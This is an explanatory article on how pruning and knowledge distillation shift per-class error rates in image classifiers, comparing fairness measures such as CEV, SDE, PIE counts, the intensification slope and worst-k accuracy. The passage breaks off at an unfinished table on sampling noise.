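# How pruning and knowledge distillation change per-class error rates in image classifiers

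## Per-class errors, pruning and distillation explained

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Developers often need a smaller network than the one they first trained, because devices such as phones and cameras have limited memory and power. Two common ways to get one are pruning, which removes parts of a network, and knowledge distillation, which trains a small network to match the outputs of a larger one. Both usually reduce accuracy only slightly, where accuracy is the share of all test images that the network labels correctly.

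Two networks can have nearly equal accuracy while one fails far more often on particular classes. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruning concentrates its accuracy losses in some classes. The pruned network in *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (Blakeney, Atkinson and colleagues, 2021) matched two alternatives in accuracy, but its miss rate on certain classes had changed by 300%. Class disparity, which many papers call "bias", is how unevenly compression changes error across classes.

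### Counting errors class by class

A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often a network gave each label to images of each class. In *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (Grandini, Bagli and Visani, 2020), each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class, so the correct answers lie on the diagonal. Suppose a test set has 100 images each of cats, dogs and trucks. The reference model is the uncompressed network, and the pruned model is a smaller version of it.

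| True class | Reference: cat / dog / truck | Pruned: cat / dog / truck |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80 / 18 / 2 | 70 / 28 / 2 |
| Dog | 16 / 82 / 2 | 10 / 88 / 2 |
| Truck | 2 / 2 / 96 | 2 / 2 / 96 |

The reference model gets 258 of the 300 images right and the pruned model 254, so accuracy falls only from 86.0% to 84.7%.

Three rates describe what happens to each class. Recall is the share of a class's own images that the network labels correctly; for cats it starts at 80%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the rest, 1 minus recall, which is the share of the class's images that the network assigns to some other class. The false positive rate (FPR) concerns everyone else's images: of all pictures that are not cats, it is the share that the network labels "cat". If the test set has $N$ images and class $i$ has $n_i$ of them, then

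$$\mathrm{FNR}_i = \frac{\mathrm{FN}_i}{n_i}, \qquad \mathrm{FPR}_i = \frac{\mathrm{FP}_i}{N - n_i},$$

where $\mathrm{FN}_i$ counts the errors along the class's row and $\mathrm{FP}_i$ the errors down its column. The denominator $N - n_i$ is the standard one for problems with many classes; *Error correction in multiclass image classification of facial emotion on unbalanced samples* (2025), for example, uses it for facial expressions.

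| Class | FNR, reference → pruned | FPR, reference → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 20% → 30% | 9% → 6% |
| Dog | 18% → 12% | 10% → 15% |
| Truck | 4% → 4% | 2% → 2% |

Pruning has cost ten cats and won back six dogs. Accuracy registers only the net loss of four images.

Accuracy can also hide poor results on small classes when class sizes are unequal. Grandini and colleagues give an example with 1,550 items in which accuracy is 68.9%, but recall for the smallest class is 8%, with 5 of its 62 items correct. If the test set has equal classes, accuracy is the plain average of the recalls, so each class counts equally, but a gain on cats can still cancel a loss on dogs.

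### Why the two kinds of error have the same total

A cat that the network labels "dog" is a false negative for cat. The same image is also a false positive for dog. Write $C_{ij}$ for the number of images of class $i$ that the network labels $j$. Adding up the misses row by row and the false alarms column by column covers the same off-diagonal cells:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{FN}_i = \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij} = \sum_j \mathrm{FP}_j .$$

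In the example both totals are 42 for the reference model (20 + 18 + 4 misses, 18 + 20 + 4 false alarms) and 46 for the pruned one. Grandini and colleagues arrive at the same fact from another direction, when they show that precision and recall coincide once one pools all classes. (Precision is the share of the images given a label that really belong to that class.)

The identity holds for the totals, but the two error counts can differ widely within a single class. For example, the pruned model misses 30 cats but wrongly labels only 12 other images "cat".

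A class can gain recall simply because the network predicts it more often. A network that labels every image "dog" has perfect dog recall and a false positive rate of 100%. In the example, the reference model labels 102 images "dog" and the pruned model labels 118. Dog recall rises from 82% to 88%, but dog precision falls from 80% to 75%. Most of this change comes from a shift in the boundary between cats and dogs toward the cats, and the total number of confusions between the two has grown only from 34 to 38. Someone who saw only the dog recall would mistakenly conclude that pruning had improved the network's recognition of dogs.

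### CIFAR-100 and the size of one error

Much of the evidence on class disparity comes from CIFAR-100, Alex Krizhevsky's set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. It has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The classes fall into 20 superclasses of five. The trees superclass, for example, contains maple, oak, palm, pine and willow.

In a test set with 100 classes and 100 images per class, each misclassified image raises the false negative rate (FNR) of its true class by 1 percentage point. It raises the false positive rate (FPR) of the predicted class by only about 0.01 point, because that class has 9,900 negatives. The average FNR is therefore 99 times the average FPR. A network with 70% accuracy has an average FNR of 30% and an average FPR of about 0.3%.

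Changes in the false positive rate would barely be visible if plotted in percentage points. Relative changes make the two error rates comparable. For a class with 30 false negatives and 30 false positives, one more of either raises the corresponding rate by 3.3% of its old value. Blakeney and colleagues use relative changes in their two summary measures, Combined Error Variance and Symmetric Distance Error. But relative changes look dramatic for classes that started with few errors. A 300% increase in FNR can mean that 2 missed images became 8, or that 20 became 80.

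### What pruning removes

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image or the previous layer's output, and at every position multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the results. The sums form a grid called a feature map. Each filter produces one feature map and contains one two-dimensional kernel for each incoming map (Li, Kadav and colleagues, 2016, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*). A filter with 3-by-3 kernels and 64 incoming maps therefore has 64 × 9 = 576 weights.

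Unstructured pruning removes individual weights from anywhere in the network. The usual method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Sparsity is the share of weights removed, so 90% sparsity leaves one weight in ten. The remaining weights are scattered through the layer, and *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) notes that an actual speedup often requires specialised hardware or software.

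Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels. Deleting the filter in the example removes its 576 weights and its feature map. Every filter in the next layer then loses the kernel it applied to that map, which removes another 1,152 weights if the next layer has 128 filters. The result is a smaller dense network that runs faster on ordinary hardware. High sparsity is harder to reach this way, since each cut removes useful weights along with useless ones.

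Li and colleagues add up the absolute values of each filter's weights (its L1 norm) and remove the filters with the smallest sums. In *Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, He and Xiao (2023) point out that a filter with a small norm can still be important, and describe other methods that look for redundant filters instead. Because the norm is calculated without images or labels, nothing in the selection step directly protects a class that depends on small weights.

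Pruning can happen at one stroke or in stages. Zhu and Gupta (2017), in *To prune, or not to prune*, introduced a gradual schedule that several of the later studies adopted. It raises the sparsity in many small steps from a starting value $s_i$ to a final value $s_f$. If $u$ is the fraction of the schedule completed, running from 0 to 1, the sparsity at that point is

$$s(u) = s_f - (s_f - s_i)(1 - u)^3 .$$

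As sparsity rises from 0 to 90%, it reaches 52% after a quarter of the schedule, 79% after half and 89% after three quarters. The cuts are large at first, when many weights are redundant, and become smaller as fewer remain. Training continues between cuts so that the remaining weights can adjust. When Zhu and Gupta pruned an InceptionV3 network to 87.5% sparsity, its accuracy nearly collapsed partway through and then recovered almost as fast, ending at 74.6%, compared with 78.1% for the unpruned network.

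Fine-tuning is further training of the weights that survive pruning. In the one-shot approach, it comes after all the pruning, while in the iterative approach, as *Neural expressiveness for beyond importance model compression* (2025) describes it, pruning and fine-tuning alternate. Fine-tuning can recover most of the accuracy lost to pruning. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) reports CIFAR-100 results for DeiT-Base, a vision transformer (a network built on attention instead of convolutions). Removing 43% of its parameters cut accuracy from 88.2% to 32.6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 84.8%.

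After a pruned network is retrained, its per-class errors reflect both the pruning and the retraining, which may not restore accuracy to each class in proportion to what it lost. Fine-tuning shifts class accuracies even without pruning. In *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), fine-tuning alone shifted them about as much as adding 70% pruning did, though part of the shift from fine-tuning was noise.

### How a student learns from a teacher

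Distillation trains a small network, the student, on the output probabilities of a larger trained network, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave the method its standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that the probabilities a teacher assigns to wrong classes contain information. For example, a good network shown a BMW will give "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. An ordinary label lacks this information because it names only the correct class.

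A classifier first computes a score $z_i$ for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax. Distillation divides the scores by a temperature $T$ beforehand:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}} .$$

Take a cat photograph for which the teacher's scores are 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for truck.

| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
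| 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 33.1% | 12.2% |
| 20 | 37.8% | 34.2% | 28.0% |

At $T = 1$ the truck class gets almost no probability. At $T = 4$ the student gets a clear signal that this cat resembles a dog much more than a truck, and at $T = 20$ the three classes have nearly equal probabilities. Raising the temperature changes the probabilities the student has to match but keeps their order, so the teacher's predicted class stays the same. After training, the student runs at $T = 1$.

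The student's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

$$L = w\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p^{\text{teacher}}_T \,\|\, p^{\text{student}}_T\right) + (1 - w)\,\mathrm{CE}\!\left(y,\, p^{\text{student}}_1\right).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gives to the correct label $y$. The distillation weight $w$ is the share of the loss that comes from matching the teacher.

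The factor $T^2$ compensates for the training signal from softened probabilities, which shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$. Suppose a student scores the same photograph 3 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. At $T = 4$ the KL term is only 0.044, while the cross-entropy is 0.718. Multiplying the KL term by $T^2 = 16$ gives 0.701, which is close to the cross-entropy. With $w = 0.7$ the total loss is 0.706.

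Most papers call the weight alpha, but they don't all apply it to the same term, so comparing values across papers requires checking which term it multiplies. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) applies alpha to the teacher's part, while *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026) applies it to the labels' part, so an alpha of 0.3 there means $w = 0.7$. In some methods, the student matches more than the final scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) lists the teacher's intermediate features and the similarities it computes as further targets.

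Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 test errors, a smaller network trained on labels alone made 146, and the same small network made 74 when it also matched the teacher at $T = 20$. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The resulting student made 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set, an FNR of 13%. Most of these misses occurred because the constant that the network adds to its score for "3" was much too low. When the researchers raised it by 3.5, errors on threes dropped from 133 to 14, while errors on the other digits rose from 73 to 95. Raising one class's score can only move images into that class, so the 22 new errors were all false positives for 3. This is the same trade as in the dog example, but here it was a good one because total errors fell from 206 to 109.

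Comparing a distilled student with a plain student, the same small network trained on labels alone, isolates the effect of distillation. A comparison with the teacher also includes the effect of the student's smaller size.

Size alone changes which classes a network gets wrong, so its effect needs to be separated from those of pruning and distillation. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 from scratch, with no pruning and no teacher. Accuracy rose from 41.7% for the smallest network (about 22,000 parameters) to 75.3% for the largest (4.7 million), and from 10% to 53% on the five worst classes. The large network also made some errors that the small one did not. The overlap between their errors was 0.35, and it would have been 0.42 if the small network had made all of the large one's errors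 too. Some of that mismatch would appear between any two training runs, but the small network's drop in accuracy on the hardest classes is too large to be explained by chance.

### Classes and demographic groups

A class is a label the network has to predict, while a demographic group describes the people in the pictures. Blakeney and colleagues use "bias" for a lower error rate on one class than on another and "fairness" for differences between groups such as men and women. They trained a network to predict hair colour in photographs of celebrities. In that task, blond is a class and male is a group, which the network never outputs.

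A class's error rate can stay the same while the error rates of groups within it change. For example, if a test set contains 90 blond women and 10 blond men, and the reference model fails to classify 18 of the women and 2 of the men as blond, both groups have a false negative rate (FNR) of 20%. If a compressed model misses 15 women and 5 men, the FNR of the class "blond" is still 20%, but the FNR for men has risen to 50%.

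Conversely, a class disparity may harm nobody. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou remark that whether a shift in class accuracies is undesirable depends on what the model is for, and they measure differences between demographic groups separately, on other datasets. In CIFAR-100, 95 of the classes are animals, plants, objects and landscapes. The other five form the superclass "people": baby, boy, girl, man and woman. A pruned network that labels more girls as boys has a higher FNR for girls, who are both a class and a demographic group.

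## Measures of how unevenly compression spreads error

A network with 100 classes has 100 false negative rates and 100 false positive rates, and compression changes most of them. Researchers have proposed several ways to summarize these changes in a single number. The measures differ in what counts as an even loss, so the same pruned network can look badly uneven on one and perfectly even on another.

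### Combined Error Variance

Blakeney, Huish and colleagues (2021), in *Simon Says*, designed Combined Error Variance (CEV) to detect networks that sacrifice one class for the benefit of another. For each class $i$ they take the relative change in the false negative rate,

$$\delta\mathrm{FNR}_i = \frac{\mathrm{FNR}_i^{\text{pruned}} - \mathrm{FNR}_i^{\text{ref}}}{\mathrm{FNR}_i^{\text{ref}}},$$

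and the relative change in the false positive rate, $\delta\mathrm{FPR}_i$, in the same way. Each class then becomes a point in a plane, with $\delta\mathrm{FPR}_i$ on one axis and $\delta\mathrm{FNR}_i$ on the other. CEV is the average squared distance from the $n$ points to their mean:

$$\mathrm{CEV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[(\delta\mathrm{FPR}_i - \overline{\delta\mathrm{FPR}})^2 + (\delta\mathrm{FNR}_i - \overline{\delta\mathrm{FNR}})^2\right].$$

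In the cat, dog and truck example the mean point is (0.056, 0.056).

| Class | $\delta$FPR | $\delta$FNR | Squared distance to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.333 | +0.500 | 0.349 |
| Dog | +0.500 | −0.333 | 0.349 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |

The average of the last column is 0.235, which is the CEV.

Subtracting the mean removes any change that all classes share. If pruning had doubled every kind of mistake in the reference model's confusion matrix, accuracy would drop from 86% to 72%, but every class would sit at the same point, (1, 1), and the CEV would be zero. CEV can therefore be interpreted only alongside accuracy.

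Improvements also raise CEV. If compression reduces the number of cats mistaken for dogs from 18 to 12 and the number of dogs mistaken for cats from 16 to 12, and changes nothing else, no class gets worse and the gap between the best and worst recall shrinks from 16 points to 10. The CEV is still 0.032, because the error rates for cats and dogs fell while the rate for trucks stayed the same. A high CEV means that error rates changed by different proportions, and finding out whether that did any harm requires looking at the individual classes.

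### Symmetric Distance Error

The same researchers noticed that a network with too little capacity tends to fall back on certain labels, such as those with more training images or those that resemble another class. Symmetric Distance Error (SDE) measures this shift. It is the average gap, per class, between the two relative changes:

$$\mathrm{SDE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\delta\mathrm{FNR}_i - \delta\mathrm{FPR}_i\right|.$$

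Cats and dogs each have a gap of 0.833 and trucks have none, so the SDE is 0.556.

On a plot of the class points, the diagonal contains the classes whose two error rates changed by the same proportion. Cats lie on the side where misses rise and false alarms fall, which usually means the network has become less likely to use that label. The pruned model labels 82 images "cat", down from 98. Dogs, whose label the pruned model uses more often than before, lie on the other side. *Simon Says* cut the training images of 15 CIFAR-100 classes, and the pruned network then predicted those classes too rarely and the rest too often. Seeing which classes gained labels and which lost them requires the plot or the signed differences, because SDE takes an absolute value, which discards the sign.

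CEV can be high while SDE stays low when a network gets worse at telling two classes apart without favouring either. If the confusions between cats and dogs double in both directions, from 18 and 16 to 36 and 32, the CEV is 0.356, higher than in the original example. The SDE is only 0.007, because each class's misses and false alarms rise by similar amounts.

The reverse case, a positive SDE with a CEV of zero, cannot occur on a fixed test set. A CEV of zero means that every class's FNR changed by the same proportion $a$ and every class's FPR by the same proportion $b$. Total misses equal total false alarms both before and after compression, so $a = b$ and the SDE is also zero.

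Both formulas need only two sets of error rates, so they can compare any two classifiers. Blakeney and colleagues used them on 12 small pretrained ImageNet networks and found one whose errors were less evenly spread than those of networks with similar accuracy. In *Biased Heritage*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2025) applied them within a single facial-expression model. They substituted a demographic group's error rates for the pruned model's and the whole test set's for the reference model's, and reported the results beside adaptations of older fairness measures such as equalized odds.

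### Two scales for the same numbers

Published values of CEV and SDE differ by orders of magnitude because the group used two scales. *Simon Says*, from June 2021, expresses the relative changes in percent. CEV squares these changes, so using percent multiplies CEV by 10,000, and the example's CEV changes from 0.235 to 2,346. The paper also divides SDE by $\sqrt{2}$, because the perpendicular distance from a point $(x, y)$ to the diagonal is $|x - y|/\sqrt{2}$. The example's SDE becomes $55.6/\sqrt{2} = 39.3$.

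In October 2021, in *Measure Twice, Cut Once*, Blakeney and colleagues dropped the $\sqrt{2}$ and divided both measures by the value for a random predictor, which gives each image a label at random with all classes equally likely. One network, pruned to 45% sparsity, appears in both papers:

| Measure | June 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | 4,237 | 0.00931 |
| SDE | 51.1 | 0.267 |

The papers list the same ten networks, and the ratio between each network's scores on the two scales is constant apart from rounding, so the rankings are identical. Working backwards from the ratios gives the random predictor a CEV of about 45.5 and an SDE of about 2.71 before scaling.

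On the October scale, a CEV of 0.5 means half the unevenness that would come from replacing the reference model with random guessing. CEV is an average of squares, so a small value can make the typical distance from the mean seem smaller than it is. The square root of 0.00931 is 0.096, so the typical distance was nearly a tenth of the random predictor's.

Random guessing is also a questionable basis for the scale, although the researchers chose it as a hypothetical worst case. In the three-class example, it would miss two thirds of every class, raising the FNR by 233% for cats but by 1,567% for trucks, where the reference model made few errors. Trucks alone account for two thirds of the random predictor's CEV of 76.9. The scale thus depends mostly on the classes that the reference model handled best, which makes normalised values hard to compare across datasets or reference models.

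The result is worse for SDE. Guessing at random raises a class's misses and false alarms by similar proportions, so the SDE of random guessing in the example is only 0.247. The pruned model's normalised SDE is $0.556/0.247 = 2.25$, more than twice the "worst case", even though the model classifies 85% of the images correctly.

### Small error counts and the missing threshold

The main weakness of both measures is that they divide by the reference model's error rate. A class that goes from 2 errors to 4 has a relative change of +100%, while one that goes from 30 to 40 has a change of only +33%, despite having five times as many additional errors. CEV squares each change's distance from the mean change. If that mean is close to zero, the squares are about 1 and 0.11, so the class with 2 additional errors gets about nine times the weight of the class with 10. If the reference model made no errors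 on a class, the relative change is undefined.

Real classes differ enough in error rate for this to matter. One of the pruned networks in *Simon Says* recognised 95.5% of CIFAR-100's trains and 76.5% of its shrews. If those were the reference rates, one more missed image would raise the FNR by 22% for trains and 4% for shrews. In the three-class example, four extra errors on trucks, two labelled "cat" and two labelled "dog", would raise the CEV from 0.235 to 0.423.

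Dividing by the starting number of errors also makes an increase count for more than the decrease that reverses it. Going from 2 errors to 4 is a change of +100%, but going from 4 to 2 is −50%. Swapping the two models can therefore change the score.

Sampling noise can also make error look more uneven than it is. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that many measures of how much a model's performance varies between groups are statistically biased. On a real dataset, differences between groups that were significant under the usual estimates were no longer significant after correction. Test results scatter around the true rates, and measures that use squares or absolute values, as CEV and SDE do, turn scatter in either direction into apparent disparity.

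*Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) corrects a plain variance by subtracting the groups' average sampling variance from the observed variance and setting negative results to zero. The reference model's recalls of 80%, 82% and 96% have a variance of 0.0076. With 100 images per class, their average sampling variance is about 0.0012, so the corrected variance is about 0.0064. CEV would need a separate correction because its relative changes are noisiest for the classes with the fewest errors.

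Even a noise-free score would not settle how much unevenness is too much. Blakeney and colleagues found no consistent threshold above which a model counts as biased, and in *Simon Says* they advise against using their measures to build a scoring system for AI models.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) gives an explicit rule for another kind of data, in which networks sort internet traffic into types of attack. A class counts as damaged if, in at least three of five runs, its recall falls by at least 10 points and by more than twice the standard deviation between training runs of the unpruned model. A common pruning recipe at 80% sparsity damaged 17 of the 34 classes by this rule. The 10-point threshold is arbitrary, but it avoids dividing by a small error count. Cats in the example lose exactly 10 points, so whether they count as damaged would depend on how much their recall varies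 from run to run.

### Pruning identified exemplars

Hooker and colleagues first compared predictions on individual images. For each dataset, they trained a population of 30 unpruned networks and another population of 30 at each of four sparsity levels. For every test image, they found each population's modal label, which is the label that the most networks in it predict. An image is a pruning identified exemplar (PIE) if the pruned population's modal label differs from the unpruned population's.

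The definition does not depend on the true label, so anyone can look for PIEs in unlabelled images, but some PIEs may be images that pruning has corrected. A confusion matrix cannot identify PIEs because it does not record which images changed predicted label. If every network in each population behaved like the single one in the example, at least 16 images would be PIEs: ten cats newly classified as "dog" and six dogs no longer classified as "cat". The number could be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel in the table.

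On ImageNet, the number of pruning-identified exemplars (PIEs) rose from 1,819 at 30% sparsity to 5,136, about a tenth of the test set, at 90%. These images were hard to classify even without pruning. An unpruned network labelled 39.8% of a sample of PIEs correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set.

Some of them are hard for people too. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 participants to describe 1,230 ImageNet images without knowing which were PIEs.

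| Property of the image | PIEs | Other images |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or inadequate label | 20.1% | 8.9% |
| Several objects, more than one plausible label | 59.2% | 39.5% |
| Class closely resembles another class | 43.6% | 8.9% |

Blakeney and colleagues object in *Simon Says* that many PIEs are images no one could label with confidence, so a changed label is weak evidence about the network. The survey partly supports them. When a photograph shows both a canoe and a paddle, a switch from one label to the other is hardly a failure. But four fifths of the PIEs had usable labels, and the largest difference in the table is for classes that merely look alike, such as rock crabs and fiddler crabs, where there is a right answer and a user may need it. *Simon Says* itself shows a PIE with a single, unobstructed subject in the centre.

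A PIE count also gives a narrow change in the majority the same weight as a complete reversal. If 16 of 30 unpruned networks label an image "canoe" and 14 label it "paddle", two changed votes can turn the image into a PIE. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) renamed PIEs "compression identified exemplars" and added a graded score, the Taxicab distance, which sums the absolute change in the number of networks choosing each label. Moving from 16–14 to 14–16 gives a distance of 4, while a unanimous switch gives 60. Two populations of unpruned networks would also disagree on some images, and comparing them would show how much of a PIE count is due to chance.

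The other objection in *Simon Says* is that the count doesn't show how errors are distributed. Two of its distilled networks each had 742 PIEs, but the CEV of one was nearly 80% higher than that of the other. *Simon Says* presents cases like this as evidence for CEV, and checks CEV against plots of the relative changes in FPR and FNR. CEV summarises those same changes, so the two were guaranteed to agree. The comparison does establish that PIE counts and CEV measure different things. A list of PIEs is most useful as a set of images to inspect, and 60 training runs is a lot of computation for a score.

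### Recall balance and the intensification slope

None of these measures accounts for each class's error rate before compression. A ten-point increase may matter more for a class that already had a high error rate. In *Recall Distortion in Neural Network Pruning and the Undecayed Pruning Algorithm*, Good, Lin and colleagues (2022) asked whether pruning widens the gaps between classes that already existed in the reference model.

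They define the recall balance of a class as its recall minus the network's overall accuracy, and the normalized recall balance as that difference divided by accuracy:

$$\bar{B}_i = \frac{R_i - A}{A},$$

where $R_i$ is the recall of class $i$ and $A$ is the accuracy. Their own example explains the division. A two-class network with 80% accuracy has recalls of 90% and 70%. After pruning, accuracy is 60% and the recalls are 70% and 50%. Both classes are still 10 points from the average, but the weaker one is now no better than a coin toss. The normalized balance registers this by growing from 1/8 to 1/6. Dividing by accuracy instead of by the class's own recall also avoids extreme values for classes whose recall is close to zero.

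The intensification ratio of a class is its normalized balance after pruning divided by the one before.

| Class | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.070 | −0.173 | 2.48 |
| Dog | −0.047 | +0.039 | −0.85 |
| Truck | +0.116 | +0.134 | 1.15 |

To summarise a whole network, Good and colleagues plot the balances after pruning against the balances before and fit a straight line through the origin. No intercept is necessary, because the balances add up to zero when all classes have the same number of test images. The intensification slope is

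$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i \bar{B}_i^{\text{ref}}\,\bar{B}_i^{\text{pruned}}}{\sum_i (\bar{B}_i^{\text{ref}})^2}.$$

Above 1, pruning has widened the existing gaps overall, and below 1 it has narrowed them. The slope in the example is 1.26.

This is a weighted average of the three ratios, with the most weight on classes that started far from the average. Trucks get 66% of the weight, although pruning did not change the label counts for any truck. Their ratio exceeds 1 only because overall accuracy fell. The unweighted average of the ratios is 0.93, which would suggest that the gaps had narrowed.

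Good and colleagues have a strong reason for the weighting. A class that starts very close to the average has a balance near zero, and dividing by it produces extreme ratios. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, a class had a recall of 90.3% against an accuracy of 90.26%, and its ratio after pruning was −64. One more error before pruning would have made the ratio large and positive. Across 30 such networks, the slopes were all between 1.3 and 1.7, while the unweighted averages ranged from −5.0 to 4.5.

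A fall in accuracy does not necessarily push the slope above 1, even though accuracy is in the denominator. When the researchers removed weights at random, which severely damages a network, the slopes were below 1 at every sparsity. However, the slope can miss large increases in unevenness because it measures only whether classes keep moving in the direction in which they already differed. After random pruning at 50% sparsity, the variance of recall across classes was about 40 times its value before pruning, but the new gaps had little to do with the old ones.

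### Worst-k class accuracy

The simplest approach is to average the error of a network's $k$ worst classes, as Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) do in *Teacher's pet*. Subtracting this average from 1 gives worst-$k$ class accuracy, which is the average recall of those classes. In the example, worst-1 accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and worst-2 accuracy from 81% to 79%. With $k = 3$, the measure equals ordinary accuracy.

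Each network has its own worst classes, so the measure shows how low per-class recall gets without tracking what happened to any particular class. If cats and dogs traded recalls, worst-1 accuracy would stay at 80%, even though cat recall had improved and dog recall had declined.

The choice of $k$ can change the conclusion. Lukasik and colleagues compared an ImageNet student distilled from a teacher of the same size with a student trained without distillation. Distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered worst-$k$ accuracy for every $k$ up to about 40, including by 2.6 points at $k = 10$. Worst-100 accuracy alone would not have revealed this drop. A very small $k$ can also fail to reveal a drop. On a version of ImageNet with few training images for most classes, both students scored 0% on their worst class, so worst-1 accuracy could not have fallen. Plotting worst-$k$ accuracy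 for all values of $k$ avoids having to choose one.

The class with the lowest measured recall in a test ranks last partly by chance, so its measured recall tends to be lower than its true recall. Choosing the weak classes on one set of data and measuring their recall on another removes this effect. Biswas does this for his traffic classifiers.

### When the measures disagree

The imaginary networks from the discussion of CEV and SDE show how far apart the measures can be.

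| Change from the reference model | Accuracy | CEV | SDE | Slope | Worst-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pruned example | 84.7% | 0.235 | 0.556 | 1.26 | 70% |
| All mistakes double | 72.0% | 0 | 0 | 2.39 | 60% |
| Only cat–dog confusions double | 74.7% | 0.356 | 0.007 | 2.46 | 62% |
| Cat–dog confusions fall to 12 each way | 89.3% | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.63 | 86% |

CEV and the slope disagree most in the second row. Doubling all mistakes lowers recall by 20 points for cats and 4 points for trucks. This change is perfectly even by CEV, because every error rate has grown by the same proportion, but severely uneven by the slope. Truck recall would have to drop from 96% to 80%, with about five times as many truck errors, for the slope to stay at 1 and every class to keep its ratio to overall accuracy. It is hard to see why an even loss should require that. However, people who rely on the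 "cat" label lose one correct answer in four, and a CEV of zero does not reflect this loss.

The change in each class's recall, in percentage points, is the safest starting point for judging harm. CEV and SDE are better for showing that a network has begun to favor some classes at the expense of others. All these measures use only the network's final labels. Some studies instead track excessive loss, the rise in a group's loss after pruning, which can reveal falling confidence before any label changes.

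| Measure | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | Both models' FPR and FNR for every class | Losses that are proportional in all classes; whether a change was a gain or a loss |
| SDE | Both models' FPR and FNR for every class | Which classes are over-guessed; confusion that grows equally in both directions |
| PIE count | Many trained networks of each kind, but no labels | How errors are spread over classes; whether an image has one right answer |
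| Intensification slope | Both models' recall for every class, with classes of equal size | New gaps unrelated to the old ones; false positives |
| Worst-$k$ accuracy | Recall for every class and a choice of $k$ | Losses outside the worst $k$; classes that trade places |

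## Telling a real class disparity from chance variation

A class's measured recall depends partly on which images are in the test set and partly on randomness in training. Either can make compression appear to help or hurt a class when it has no real effect on that class.

### Few test images per class

If a network would correctly label a share $p$ of all possible images of a class, its recall on $n$ randomly chosen ones has a standard error of

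$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The standard error of a class's recall is the typical distance between the measured recall and the true one. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so at 80% recall the standard error is 4 points, and a class with a true recall of 80% could easily score 75% or 85%. ImageNet has only 50 per class, and at 75% recall the standard error is about 6 points.

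Testing two networks on the same images removes some of this noise, because images that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. McNemar's test uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. In the earlier example, pruning cut cat recall from 80% to 70%. If the pruned model missed ten cats that the original recognized and recognized none that the original missed, a split that lopsided would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002). If it missed 20 and recognized ten new ones, the recalls would be the same, but the evidence of a real difference would be much weaker (p = 0.10).

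Researchers can run this test only if they save the prediction for every image. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026), which compares ways of fine-tuning image classifiers, could not use it on a dataset of bird species because the earlier code had recorded only total scores.

### Randomness in training

Two uncompressed networks with the same design and training data also have different per-class error rates, because training starts from random weights, shuffles the images and usually crops or flips them at random. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, trained the same network on CIFAR-100 ten times. Overall accuracy averaged 73.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points between runs, but recall for individual classes varied far more.

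Fixing the random seed, the number that determines all these random choices, still left a standard deviation of 0.28 points in accuracy. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that changes from run to run, and the rounding errors depend on that order.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) helps to estimate the chance variation within a class. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and found that errors on different images were almost independent. A network that missed one image was hardly more likely than the others to miss another. Independent errors would produce a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.145 percentage points across runs, and Jordan observed 0.149.

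If errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images. A CIFAR-100 class has a hundredth of the test images, so the standard deviation of 0.25 points for overall accuracy becomes about 2.5 points for a single class. The true figure may well be higher, because errors within a class can be correlated. For example, a model that predicts "cat" slightly more often after one training run classifies several more cats correctly and several more dogs incorrectly, and these changes largely cancel in overall accuracy.

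Averaging over many runs reduces the variation from retraining but cannot make up for a small test set. With one network, both sources together produce the standard error of 4 points for a class with 80% recall. If retraining contributes 2.5 points, the choice of test images contributes 3.1, because the squares add ($2.5^2 + 3.1^2 \approx 4^2$).

| Training runs averaged | Part due to training | Part due to the images | Standard error of recall |
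|---|---|---|---|
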